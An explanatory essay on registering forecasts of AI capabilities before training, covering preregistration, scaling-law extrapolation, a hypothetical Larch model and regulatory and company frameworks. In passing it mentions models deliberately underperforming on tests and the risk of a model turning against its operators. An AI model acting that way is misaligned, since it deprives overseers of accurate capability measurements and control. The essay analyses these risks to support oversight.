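# Registering forecasts of an AI model's capabilities before training, to identify unexpected jumps

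## What a capability forecast is and why a miss might matter

A capability forecast is a prediction of how well an AI model will do on named tests. Developers already rely on rough forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies would spend that without some idea of what they will get. Some researchers and policy writers also want developers to write down, before training a model, the results they expect and how far off they might be, and to hold a review if the finished model's results fall outside that range. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for licensing large models in the United States, would make such estimates a condition of permission to train.

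The idea of registering forecasts comes from medicine and psychology, where many researchers register a study before they see its data. In AI, proponents hope that a badly wrong forecast will reveal that a developer does not understand the model it has built.

### The vocabulary

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of text. The *training loss* is the error that remains in those predictions. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic steps in the whole run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that developers plan this number carefully, for technical and financial reasons. A forecaster can therefore know it roughly before the model exists. Compute alone is not enough to forecast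 capabilities, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP every year. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which evaluators can test while the run continues.

The next stage is *post-training*, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards it for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone. This makes capabilities harder to forecast from the size of the pre-training run.

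A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred real software bugs for a model to fix. The score depends on both the model and *elicitation*, which means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out its best performance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists bypassing the model's safeguards as an elicitation method, since a determined user might do the same.

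A *dangerous-capability threshold* is an ability that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had it. Several companies have named these thresholds in advance. One example is the ability to give a person with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon.

### What a list of dangers leaves out

A threshold guards against a danger that somebody has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure for its member companies in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The companies work out with experts how a serious harm might come about, then build tests for the abilities it would require. If a model gains an ability that appears in none of those scenarios, they might not test for it.

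Capability forecasts would matter less if models improved evenly across tasks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how a model's loss, a measure of its average prediction error, falls along a predictable curve as developers increase data, compute and model size in the right proportions, while its performance on a particular task can change abruptly. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that its next model will be better without knowing which tasks it will be better at.

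A general forecast covers broad tests of mathematics, coding or scientific knowledge, most of them harmless. If the model scores far outside the forecast, the developer misunderstood some part of its own training process, though the result doesn't demonstrate any particular danger. The miss matters because the developer relies on the same understanding when it assumes that the model lacks dangerous abilities nobody has tested. But a miss doesn't prove that this assumption is wrong, since a developer can misjudge a coding score for a mundane reason and still understand everything else well.

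Evaluators already respond to surprising results, but informally. AISI starts with quick automated tests and moves to more intensive ones if the quick tests produce "concerning or surprising findings". Recording a forecast would let evaluators define in advance which results count as surprising.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan explains how prediction is linked to understanding. Chan argues that users will put a model into far more situations than any evaluator can test, so a test result is of little use unless somebody knows how it carries over to the rest. He proposes examining the people who vouch for a model by showing them its results on some tests and having them predict its results on others.

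In his worked example, a regulator licenses high-risk models. The developer submits a model along with its test results. The regulator then builds new tests in the same category with more varied inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run the tests. The developer reads a detailed description of each test and predicts whether the model will succeed. A developer that gets about half the predictions right has done no better than chance. The regulator could respond by asking for more evaluations, attaching stricter monitoring to the release, or blocking the release until the developer predicts better.

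Chan's predictors have a finished model, and he wants to know whether they understand how its behaviour generalises. Someone who forecasts before training has only the training recipe, so their forecast tests whether they understand what that recipe will produce. Forecasting this early is much harder, but it doesn't require a monitored environment, because there is no model yet that forecasters could use to cheat.

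Chan has doubts about his own proposal that also apply to forecasts made before training. A developer unsure how far its tests generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. If those tests were all reassuring, it is not obvious that a few surprises should count against the model. It may also be that nobody predicts such results well, in which case a poor score would reveal nothing about this developer. Chan therefore suggests a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. A developer that predicts worse than they do probably has little insight into its own model. The same comparison would suit a missed forecast, since a miss that any informed outsider would also have made is weak evidence against the developer.

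Chan argues that underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because people may then release something more capable than they believed. But a regulator that punished only underestimates would encourage developers to inflate their forecasts, so he wants whoever judges a forecast to assess the reasoning behind it as well as the number.

### What registration adds

People who know how something turned out tend to believe they would have predicted it. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation formed after seeing the data a postdiction, and describes how easily it is mistaken for a prediction. Even an honest biomedical researcher might predict that a treatment will "improve health", measure five outcomes, and then decide that the one that improved was the relevant one.

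An AI developer has at least as much room to choose, since it can pick the benchmarks, the way the model is prompted, and the baseline. A score that looks like a large jump from the company's last model may look ordinary compared with the progress of the whole industry, and a manager with a release date to meet will find the second comparison more convincing. Preregistration removes this choice because the researcher commits to a plan before knowing the results, usually by posting it to an independent registry that preserves it.

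In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on were registered, and 2 reported such a benefit. In 12 of those 25, some other cardiovascular measure improved significantly, so nearly half of the research teams could have claimed a success if they had been free to choose their main outcome at the end. The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so other changes around 2000 may have contributed to the difference. Nosek and colleagues conceded in 2017 that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible.

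A capability forecast needs both a prediction and an analysis plan, two commitments that Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, argues the literature conflates. The prediction is the expected score. The analysis plan specifies the benchmark version, the prompts, the tools and the computing budget, and a developer that registers "52 percent" without specifying these has committed to very little. The developer also has to publish every comparison it planned, which *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists among the key features of preregistration. Otherwise it could register twenty forecasts and report only the twelve that came true. The forecast must also be specific enough to fail. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* contrasts tests that could overturn an explanation with tests that only confirm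 a trivial regularity, and a forecast of "somewhere between 10 and 95 percent" allows only the second kind of test.

AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration, though *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that they should, and a few researchers have tried it. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their datasets, model settings and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, then ran the study on six models that did not exist on that date. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) covers 466 training runs of small experimental systems in which an ability arrives suddenly. One forecasting rule, fixed beforehand, gave ranges that covered all ten new runs. A family of detectors that had initially looked spectacular failed its registered confirmation test. Results from small systems prove little about the largest models,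 but failures like that of the detectors tend to go unreported when nobody has registered a test in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it, so fixing a plan too early can lock them into a bad test. Nosek and colleagues discuss the same problem in psychology, using the example of a researcher who finds that some infants in her study fall asleep, which her registered plan did not cover. They say she should record the change to her plan and her reasons, so that readers can judge its effect. This works best if she records the change before she knows the outcome, and the same is true for a developer that has to repair a benchmark.

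### The loop

Put together, the scheme has five steps.

1. Forecast. The developer predicts a result for each named test and declares a *tolerance range*, the span of results that it will accept as consistent with the prediction.
2. Register. It deposits the prediction, the method, the range and the test conditions with someone who keeps a dated copy, before anyone can know the results. This makes it a *registered forecast*.
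3. Test. Evaluators run the tests under the registered conditions, on the finished model and perhaps on checkpoints.
4. Compare. A result outside the tolerance range, above or below it, is a *surprise*. A *review trigger*, also written in advance, says which surprise obliges the developer to stop, re-test or report.
5. Review. Reviewers first look for measurement faults and changed test conditions. A surprise on the high side that remains once they have ruled these out is a *capability jump*. Whatever they learn goes into the next forecast.

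A hypothetical developer has a model, Larch 1, that repairs 40 percent of the faults in a software benchmark. Before training its successor, Larch 2, the company trains a few small versions, extrapolates from their results, and registers a forecast of 52 percent, with a tolerance range of 46 to 58 percent. A score above 63 percent triggers a review and delays the release.

Larch 2 scores 71. The reviewers find that the testers gave it twice the registered working time. They repeat the test with the correct time and get 67, still well above the forecast range, so the capability jump is real. They trace it to a new post-training stage that rewarded the model for running its own code and checking the output. The small versions had not gone through that stage. There is nothing sinister in this, but the same habit could help a model find security holes, and the company had planned only a light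 test of that skill because it expected a weaker model. It now tests the skill thoroughly and will include the new stage in its next forecast.

If Larch 2 had scored 30, the company would also have had reason to investigate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an unexpectedly low score can mean that the test setup is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

### Three baselines

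A result is unexpected only relative to a baseline, and people discussing AI progress often switch between three baselines. How unexpected Larch 2's corrected score of 67 percent is depends on which one is used.

| Baseline | What it draws on | Expected score | How 67 percent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the recipe | The training plan for Larch 2 itself | 46 to 58 | A surprise |
| Industry trend | Leading models from all developers over several years | About 68 | Ordinary |
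| Previous model | Larch 1 | 40 | A gain of 27 points |

The best-known industry trend is the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, which researchers measure by the time a person would need. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time grew from a few seconds in 2019 to two and a half hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. This trend can show whether the field is speeding up, but a company whose model falls on the trend line may not understand its own training run, since the model can land there by luck. The line also depends on which years are included, so a forecaster who can choose them after seeing a result can make many results look normal.

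Comparing a new model with the previous one is the easiest of the three, and companies do it routinely. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe to release, the developer has some grounds for treating it as safe in that respect. A higher score is less informative, because developers build new models to get higher scores. A developer may have expected a gain of 27 points, and may be surprised to see no gain if it used ten times the compute.

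Only the forecast from the recipe tests the developer's own understanding, so it is the scheme's central baseline.

### Unexpected and dangerous are different things

A surprise is a result that differs from what was expected, but whether it is dangerous depends on what someone, or the model itself, could do with the ability. An unexpected talent for cryptic crosswords would threaten nobody. If a developer correctly forecasts that its next model will match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, the result triggers no review, even though the model may be very dangerous. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* points out that harmful properties, such as toxic output, can grow with scale alongside useful ones. A developer that foresees such growth still needs thresholds and the tests that go with them.

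Even an accurate forecast of a test score leaves it uncertain what the model will do in the real world. Bengio and colleagues observe that a model scoring 90 percent on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. They add that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if scores were easy to predict. The gap between test scores and real-world behavior is probably widest for the question that worries safety researchers most, which is whether a model would turn against its operators once it had a real opportunity. Nobody can safely give a model that opportunity as a test, and a developer's good record of forecasting coding scores gives little reason to trust its prediction of what the model would do.

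## Proposals that tie a review to a missed forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes how the company used much smaller models to predict the final loss of its language model GPT-4 and the model's results on a set of programming problems. OpenAI planned next to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same.

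The plan was stricter than OpenAI's practice with GPT-4. OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after the run started, without using partial results. It registered its predictions for the programming problems before training finished, using only information it had before training began. Registering late did no harm if the forecasters were careful, but outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at an early checkpoint, and they learned the forecasts and the results from the same document. Depositing a forecast with a third party before the run starts would make that trust unnecessary.

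It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer has since published a forecast of this kind. OpenAI promised only to register predictions, which it could do privately. It also did not say how far off a prediction could be before it counted as wrong, or what the company would do in that case.

### Applying for permission to train

*Certified Safe*, an American licensing blueprint from August 2024, addresses both gaps, but it covers what happens after a missed forecast in much more detail than how to measure a miss. It describes a regulator called the Federal AI Administration, which would certify AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's approval at each of a series of gates. The process would cover only models with a planned training compute above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold taken from a 2023 executive order,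 so that the agency could concentrate on a small number of very large projects.

The developer's first major task is to apply for permission to train. The application describes the model's architecture and training data in full, gives a timeline with the compute for the run, and sets out the safety measures and data centre security. It also includes predictions of the model's performance, for example on benchmarks, at various checkpoints during training, with tolerance ranges that reflect "statistical variance or uncertainty".

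The developer has to support these numbers with data and arguments. It might use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its compute, data or parameters. It might also cite the abilities of earlier models or the expected effect of a change in architecture. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials then examines the case, and can demand any relevant information or call in further experts. If the board is not convinced that the arguments are reasonable, it will probably refuse permission. The board looks at the reasoning as well as the number, which is close to what Chan wanted from whoever judges a forecast.

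The regulator also uses the forecast to decide how well the developer must guard the model. A more capable model is a more tempting target for thieves, so it may need a data centre that can withstand a state's hackers. The safeguards should include a buffer, so that they still hold if the model turns out somewhat more capable than predicted.

A missed forecast also matters because the regulator chose the model's safeguards to fit that forecast. If the model's capabilities exceed the forecast by more than the buffer, it has the wrong safeguards, even if the cause is mundane and regardless of what the miss reveals about the developer's understanding.

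The blueprint is vaguer about the width of the range. It allows wide ranges for particularly novel models and calls for the developer to adjust its estimates as training proceeds. Wide ranges are fair to a developer that tries something new, but they also mean that the models that are hardest to predict face the loosest test. The blueprint also doesn't specify how likely the result should be to fall within the range. Two companies with the same knowledge could therefore declare ranges of 46 to 58 percent and 35 to 70 percent, and both could truthfully say that their range reflects their uncertainty. The board would have to settle such differences case by case.

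### What follows a miss at a checkpoint

Once training starts, the developer evaluates the checkpoints, fine-tuning each one first to bring out what it can do. The blueprint suggests running the least demanding tests very often, more demanding ones less often, and the full set on a regular schedule. A sudden gain should show up in the least demanding tests before the next full round.

If a result falls outside its tolerance range, the developer has to revise its forecasts for the rest of the run, but it doesn't necessarily have to explain the miss. The blueprint's reasoning is that a developer that understood the new ability would probably have predicted it, and that large models are hard to explain anyway. The regulator can instead regain confidence if the revised forecasts come true. The developer can also argue that the new abilities are no cause for significant concern. Training continues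 in the meantime unless the board steps in.

A revised forecast is a weaker test than the original because the developer has already seen part of the curve, and the next checkpoint may be only weeks away. The developer might well predict the fourth result by drawing a line through the last three, without knowing why the first was a surprise. Accurate revised forecasts would help the regulator decide what security the model needs from now on, but they would provide much less evidence of whether the developer understands what else the model has learned.

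If the revised forecasts are for a much more capable model than the developer described in its application, the developer has to raise the level of safety and security, both for the run and for the sites where it takes place. In extreme cases, the board can force the developer to pause. The blueprint's example is a model that reaches the state of the art only a third of the way through training and still has a lot of improvement ahead.

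The board can also pause a run if it concludes that the run would probably not have been permitted with the new projections. Otherwise, a developer could get a permit for a modest model and then train a much more capable one under the same permit.

Both kinds of pause are a matter of judgment, with no equivalent of the 63 percent line in the Larch example, above which a review starts automatically. Discretion makes sense to the extent that a surprise in crossword-solving and a surprise in hacking deserve different treatment. But the board would have to use it during a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the developer's lawyers explain what each idle day costs. A rule agreed beforehand would be easier to defend then.

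The developer must revise its forecasts after a miss in either direction, but the harsher measures, raising the security level or stopping the run, apply only when the model scores above its forecast range. This suits a regulator worried mainly about a stolen or dangerous model, but it fits less well with the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a low score may come from a faulty test or from a model underperforming on purpose.

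The timing of checkpoints also matters. In the Larch example, the jump came from a new stage of post-training, so every pre-training checkpoint could have matched its forecast. *Certified Safe* counts fine-tuning as part of training, and a checkpoint after the new stage would have caught the jump. But when the blueprint appeared, pre-training used the vast majority of the compute, so a regulator that spaced checkpoints evenly by compute would have placed nearly all of them during pre-training.

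A surprise can also change the conditions for release. While the model trains, the regulator and the developer draw up the requirements it must meet, based partly on the checkpoint results. Aviation regulators similarly add requirements for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. If checkpoints suggested that a model could navigate the internet by itself, the AI regulator might require proof that it obeys robots.txt files, which list the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid.

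The proposal depends on a hypothetical agency, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges several obstacles. A developer might falsify its test results or secretly use a model inside the company. As algorithms improve, a compute threshold may no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. The process might also slow American companies down. *Certified Safe* still recommends that any regulatory scheme consider forecasts at checkpoints, to find out how unpredictable training is. A government could ask for these forecasts without setting up a licensing system.

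### Asking for forecasts without a licence

The British government had already published a much milder version. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a catalogue of safety practices, released a few days before Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November. It suggests that developers assess a model's risks before building it, because even an unreleased model can leak, and that they keep watching for "unexpected developments" that might change the assessment. Such a development "could also trigger a new risk assessment".

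The catalogue doesn't include recording expectations in advance, though, so the company would decide after the fact whether a development had been unexpected. It sets a stricter standard for danger thresholds, which should rest on observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed the line. The same standard would suit forecasts, which could meet it by including a tolerance range. The government stressed that it was not mandating or even suggesting any particular combination of these practices.

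The catalogue's language about surprises is looser for a good reason. It warns that no set of tests chosen in advance is likely to detect every risk reliably, and recommends that developers take account of worrying findings from open-ended exploration. A registered forecast can't account for such findings, because it covers only the tests named in advance.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that developers tell governments what they expect from a training run before it begins. The proposal builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, where appropriate, and to be open about how they do it. The disclosures would include the dates of the run, the expected compute, a description of the data, the model's expected capability level, and whether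 the model is expected to come near any risk threshold.

The government would then check whether these figures fit together. Scaling laws imply that compute, the amount of data and the length of the run should be in some proportion to one another, and that together they should roughly predict the model's abilities. A company might, for example, plan to use ten times as much compute as last time but expect a model of about the same ability. Belfield writes that such a mismatch "could prompt further questions".

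Those questions would come before the run, which is also when *Certified Safe* would have its board do its work, but Belfield doesn't add a formal review for a forecast that later fails. The check could expose an implausibly low forecast, but it would not identify a plausible one that turned out to be wrong, which is the more interesting case for finding capability jumps. Belfield expects surprises and therefore also wants companies to disclose how they will monitor the model during training.

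Companies would probably object that the information is commercially sensitive, since it could tell competitors when a model will appear, how good it will be and what it cost. Belfield proposes weighing the public benefit against the commercial harm and, where necessary, giving the full details only to trusted parties such as the company's home government. That would be enough for registration, which only requires that someone outside the company hold a dated copy. Registering should also take little extra work, because a company that honours its 2024 commitments ought to have predicted its model's capability level already.

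### Forecasting when a threshold will fall

A developer can also pick a score that would worry it and predict when one of its models will reach it, rather than predict what score a given model will get. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts a draft policy that takes this approach, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The draft is a template for companies whose models are still well behind the leaders.

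The company sets upper limits on its models' scores on general benchmarks and on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. It then fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute a model would need to exceed those limits. Its chief executive and staff receive periodic forecasts of when that might happen, and the company discusses its scores and estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. If a model reaches a limit, a stricter set of rules takes effect immediately.

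Suppose a company expects to reach its hacking threshold of 30 percent at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and predicts that its next model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, will score 12 percent. The model scores 28 percent. Under *Certified Safe*, this would be a clear miss if the company had declared any reasonable range. The strict rules in the METR draft would not apply, because the model is still below the threshold. The company would presumably lower its estimate of the compute needed to reach the threshold at the next update, but the draft doesn't require it to find out why the first estimate was so far off.

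Once the stricter rules apply, the draft requires the company to write a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, before scaling up a leading model. The case must establish that the next round of scaling will not take the model past a dangerous level of ability without the necessary protections. The evidence includes test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour. A third party must approve the case, and the company may then scale up only as far as the case allows.

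This is in effect a forecast with an upper limit but no lower one. If the model exceeds the limit, the company must put the protections in place or halt development until it can. That consequence is firmer than any the board in *Certified Safe* is required to impose, but only danger triggers it, so a harmless surprise of any size would not. According to the draft, these stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced companies.

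The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, includes a similar forecasting duty. Developers of the most capable models sort risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Developers must also state their assumptions and explain how uncertain they are. The clause doesn't require a review or impose a penalty if an estimate proves wrong.

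Forecasting a date is also a poor test of whether a developer understands its models. A company that can accurately predict what a given training recipe will produce may still reach a tier a year late because its chips arrived late, or early because it raised more money than it expected. METR's draft avoids much of this problem by stating the forecast in compute.

Companies now write documents to show how they meet such requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its safety practices to the EU code and to a California law on frontier AI. A company that has to give its timeline estimates in such a document puts a prediction on record, even if nobody has to act if the prediction is wrong.

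### Safety buffers and compute intervals

Some company rules, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, contain no explicit forecast but rely on an assumption about how fast models improve. Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals and sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. It should be wide enough that a model which passes one round of tests will not reach the dangerous level before the next.

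The width of that gap depends on a prediction of the largest plausible gain between two rounds of testing. Google DeepMind allows for this prediction being wrong. It may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the gap is no longer adequate. Of these company rules, this one comes closest to a response to surprise itself, because it can apply before any model has become dangerous. But the rule only permits these steps, and the company decides for itself when progress has become too fast. An outsider could check that decision if the company had recorded the largest gain it expected between two tests.

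Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to require new tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. *Effective compute* counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw arithmetic, so a model trained twice as efficiently on twice the hardware has four times as much. The rule set when Anthropic had to test but did not require it to forecast the results, so Anthropic could comply by testing on time, however surprising the results were.

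METR's draft still has it, along with a requirement to repeat the tests at least every six months. The repeat tests are meant to catch gains from better post-training, which can make a model considerably more capable without a new pre-training run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* likewise says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This complicates every proposal that places the forecast "before training", because a company that keeps improving one model in small steps has to decide which steps are big enough to need a new forecast.

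Anthropic's test of whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the company's capability trend is closer to a check for surprises than the buffer or the fourfold rule.

### OpenAI's rules after 2023

OpenAI's safety rules might have been the natural place to carry out the plan from its GPT-4 report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), issued nine months after the report, described itself as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". The introduction to the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead refers to tracking and preparing for abilities that create new risks of severe harm. One changed sentence is weak evidence about what OpenAI does internally, and the company may well forecast as much as before.

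In practice, the rules give OpenAI a strong reason to forecast. A model at the High level of capability needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and OpenAI can identify that level by testing the finished model. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. By the time a test shows that a model has become Critical, part of that development is already over, so the company has to predict when a model will reach that level. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI has committed to reassess them if new evidence emerges. A failed forecast would ordinarily count as new evidence, but the company itself would have to notice the failure and decide that it matters.

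Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its model Astra had come near the Critical level for cyberattacks. The new monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20 percent. If a forecast determines which safeguards are used, a developer that predicts too much capability may use this extra compute unnecessarily, and one that predicts too little may train a dangerous model without the monitoring.

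The following month the company moved closer to the idea of an application before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal, partly because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. A registered capability forecast would fit easily into this documentation, as METR's draft shows. Including one would also address the timing problem in the Larch example. The new post-training stage there was a form of reinforcement learning, so the developer would have had to produce the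 documentation before continuing it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on the monitoring improvements they should make before crossing each threshold. Eight days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants to base the common benchmarks on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

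Perplexity is another way to express a model's average prediction error. It equals *e* to the power *L*, where *L* is the loss per fragment of text, measured in natural logarithms. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely continuations. Since loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, a developer could probably forecast before a run whether the model would cross a perplexity threshold, and arrange monitoring in time.

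The same smoothness makes perplexity a poor way to detect capability jumps, because it averages over so much text that one new skill hardly changes it. A registered forecast would need to cover the other evaluations too.

### The proposals side by side

The table lists the terms of each proposal or rule. In several, the forecast and the response concern different things, so the last column gives the closest equivalent to a response to a missed forecast.

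| Proposal or rule | Who forecasts | What | When | Range | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 plan | The developer | Performance across various capabilities | Before a large run | None given | Nothing specified |
| *Certified Safe* | The developer, with a regulator checking | Performance at checkpoints | Before training, with revisions during it | A tolerance range, wider for novel models | Revised forecasts; tighter security if the model looks much stronger; possibly a pause |
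| UK government catalogue | The developer | Risks, with no specific scores | Before development and throughout | None given | Possibly a new risk assessment |
| Belfield | The developer | Capability level and closeness to risk thresholds | Before training | None given | Questions if the forecast doesn't fit the compute, data and duration |
| METR draft | The developer, in consultation with an auditor | Compute needed to reach a threshold | Periodically, and before scaling up | An upper limit in the safety case | Protections or a halt if a model reaches a dangerous level |
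| EU Code of Practice | The developer | When a model will exceed the highest risk tier so far | In its safety framework | Dates or probabilities, if the developer chooses | Nothing specified in the clause |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The developer, implicitly | Largest gain between two rounds of tests | When it sets the alert threshold | The safety buffer | Possibly more frequent tests or a new alert threshold |
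| Anthropic's former rule | Nobody | No score; a fourfold rise in effective compute set off new tests | During scaling | None | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The developer, implicitly | Whether a model will reach the Critical level | Early enough to have safeguards during development | Capability levels in place of a range | Reassessed safeguards if new evidence emerges |

Only *Certified Safe* treats a result outside a declared range as sufficient reason to act, whether or not the model has come near a dangerous threshold. It also requires the most from its forecasters, who must predict a model's performance at several points in a training run before it starts.

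## Forecasting a model from smaller models built the same way

A developer can forecast a model's capabilities before training it by training smaller versions with the same data, architecture and methods, measuring how much they improve with size, and extending the trend to the full-sized model. Regulators and competitors don't know how the model will be built, so they have to base their forecasts on already released models.

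### The curve that loss follows

For GPT-4, OpenAI extended the trend with a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training and *C* is the training compute. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The rest of the loss, a × C^b, is avoidable error. The constant *a* is the avoidable error at one unit of compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the avoidable error shrinks as compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^b.

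Suppose the company behind Larch 2 trains three small versions with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and their losses are 2.60, 2.30 and 2.09. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, or 70 percent as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 70 percent as much as the one before, the remaining reductions total 0.49, so the floor is 2.09 − 0.49 = 1.60. With compute in units of 10^20 FLOP, the fitted values are a = 1.00, b = −0.155 and c = 1.60. Larch 2 will use 10^25 FLOP, three tenfold increases above the largest small version, which reduces the avoidable error from 0.49 to about 0.17.

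| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| 10^21 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| 10^22 | 2.09 | 0.49 |
| 10^25 (forecast for Larch 2) | 1.77 | 0.17 |

A forecaster who left out the floor and drew a pure power law through the last two runs would predict 1.57, which is lower than any amount of compute could achieve. If the largest of the three runs had come out at 2.10 instead of 2.09, the same arithmetic would give a floor of 1.70 and a forecast of 1.82, so a measurement error of 0.01 would change the forecast by 0.05. In practice, forecasters train many more than three models and fit the curve to all of them at once, which averages out some of the noise.

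Many developers replace compute with two separate quantities, the number of parameters *N* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the number of tokens *D* (the fragments of text the model trains on):

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the irreducible loss, and the forecaster fits the other four constants to the small runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little, and end up with a different loss. The formula with compute alone predicts the same loss for both. If the developer always splits its compute optimally between model size and data, the longer formula reduces to the compute-only one, with b = −αβ/(α + β).

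### What "the same way" requires

The small models have to be trained with settings that suit their size. These settings, called *hyperparameters*, include the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size and kept the best, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations, they saw a law but it extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

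Larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameter choices. About 8 percent of the hyperparameter combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A developer that tunes all its models equally carelessly will therefore hurt the performance of the small ones most. The curve will look steeper than it is, and the forecast will probably overstate the large model's performance.

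Mistakes of this kind once misled much of the field. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should put most extra compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount that later research traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as how to count parameters and tune hyperparameters. By then several companies had trained large models on too little data.

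Even well-tuned small models can respond differently from large ones to a change in the training recipe. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which the company ended pre-training with the practice questions for two mathematics benchmarks. A model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24 percent on one benchmark and 6.4 percent on the other, while the flagship model, with 405 billion parameters, barely improved. A forecast for the flagship that included the small model's gain would have been too high.

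### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures. The prediction was very close to the actual loss, though OpenAI showed it only on a graph and gave no figure for the error.

Loss on code doesn't tell anyone whether a model can write a working program, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using this formula:

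−mean of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

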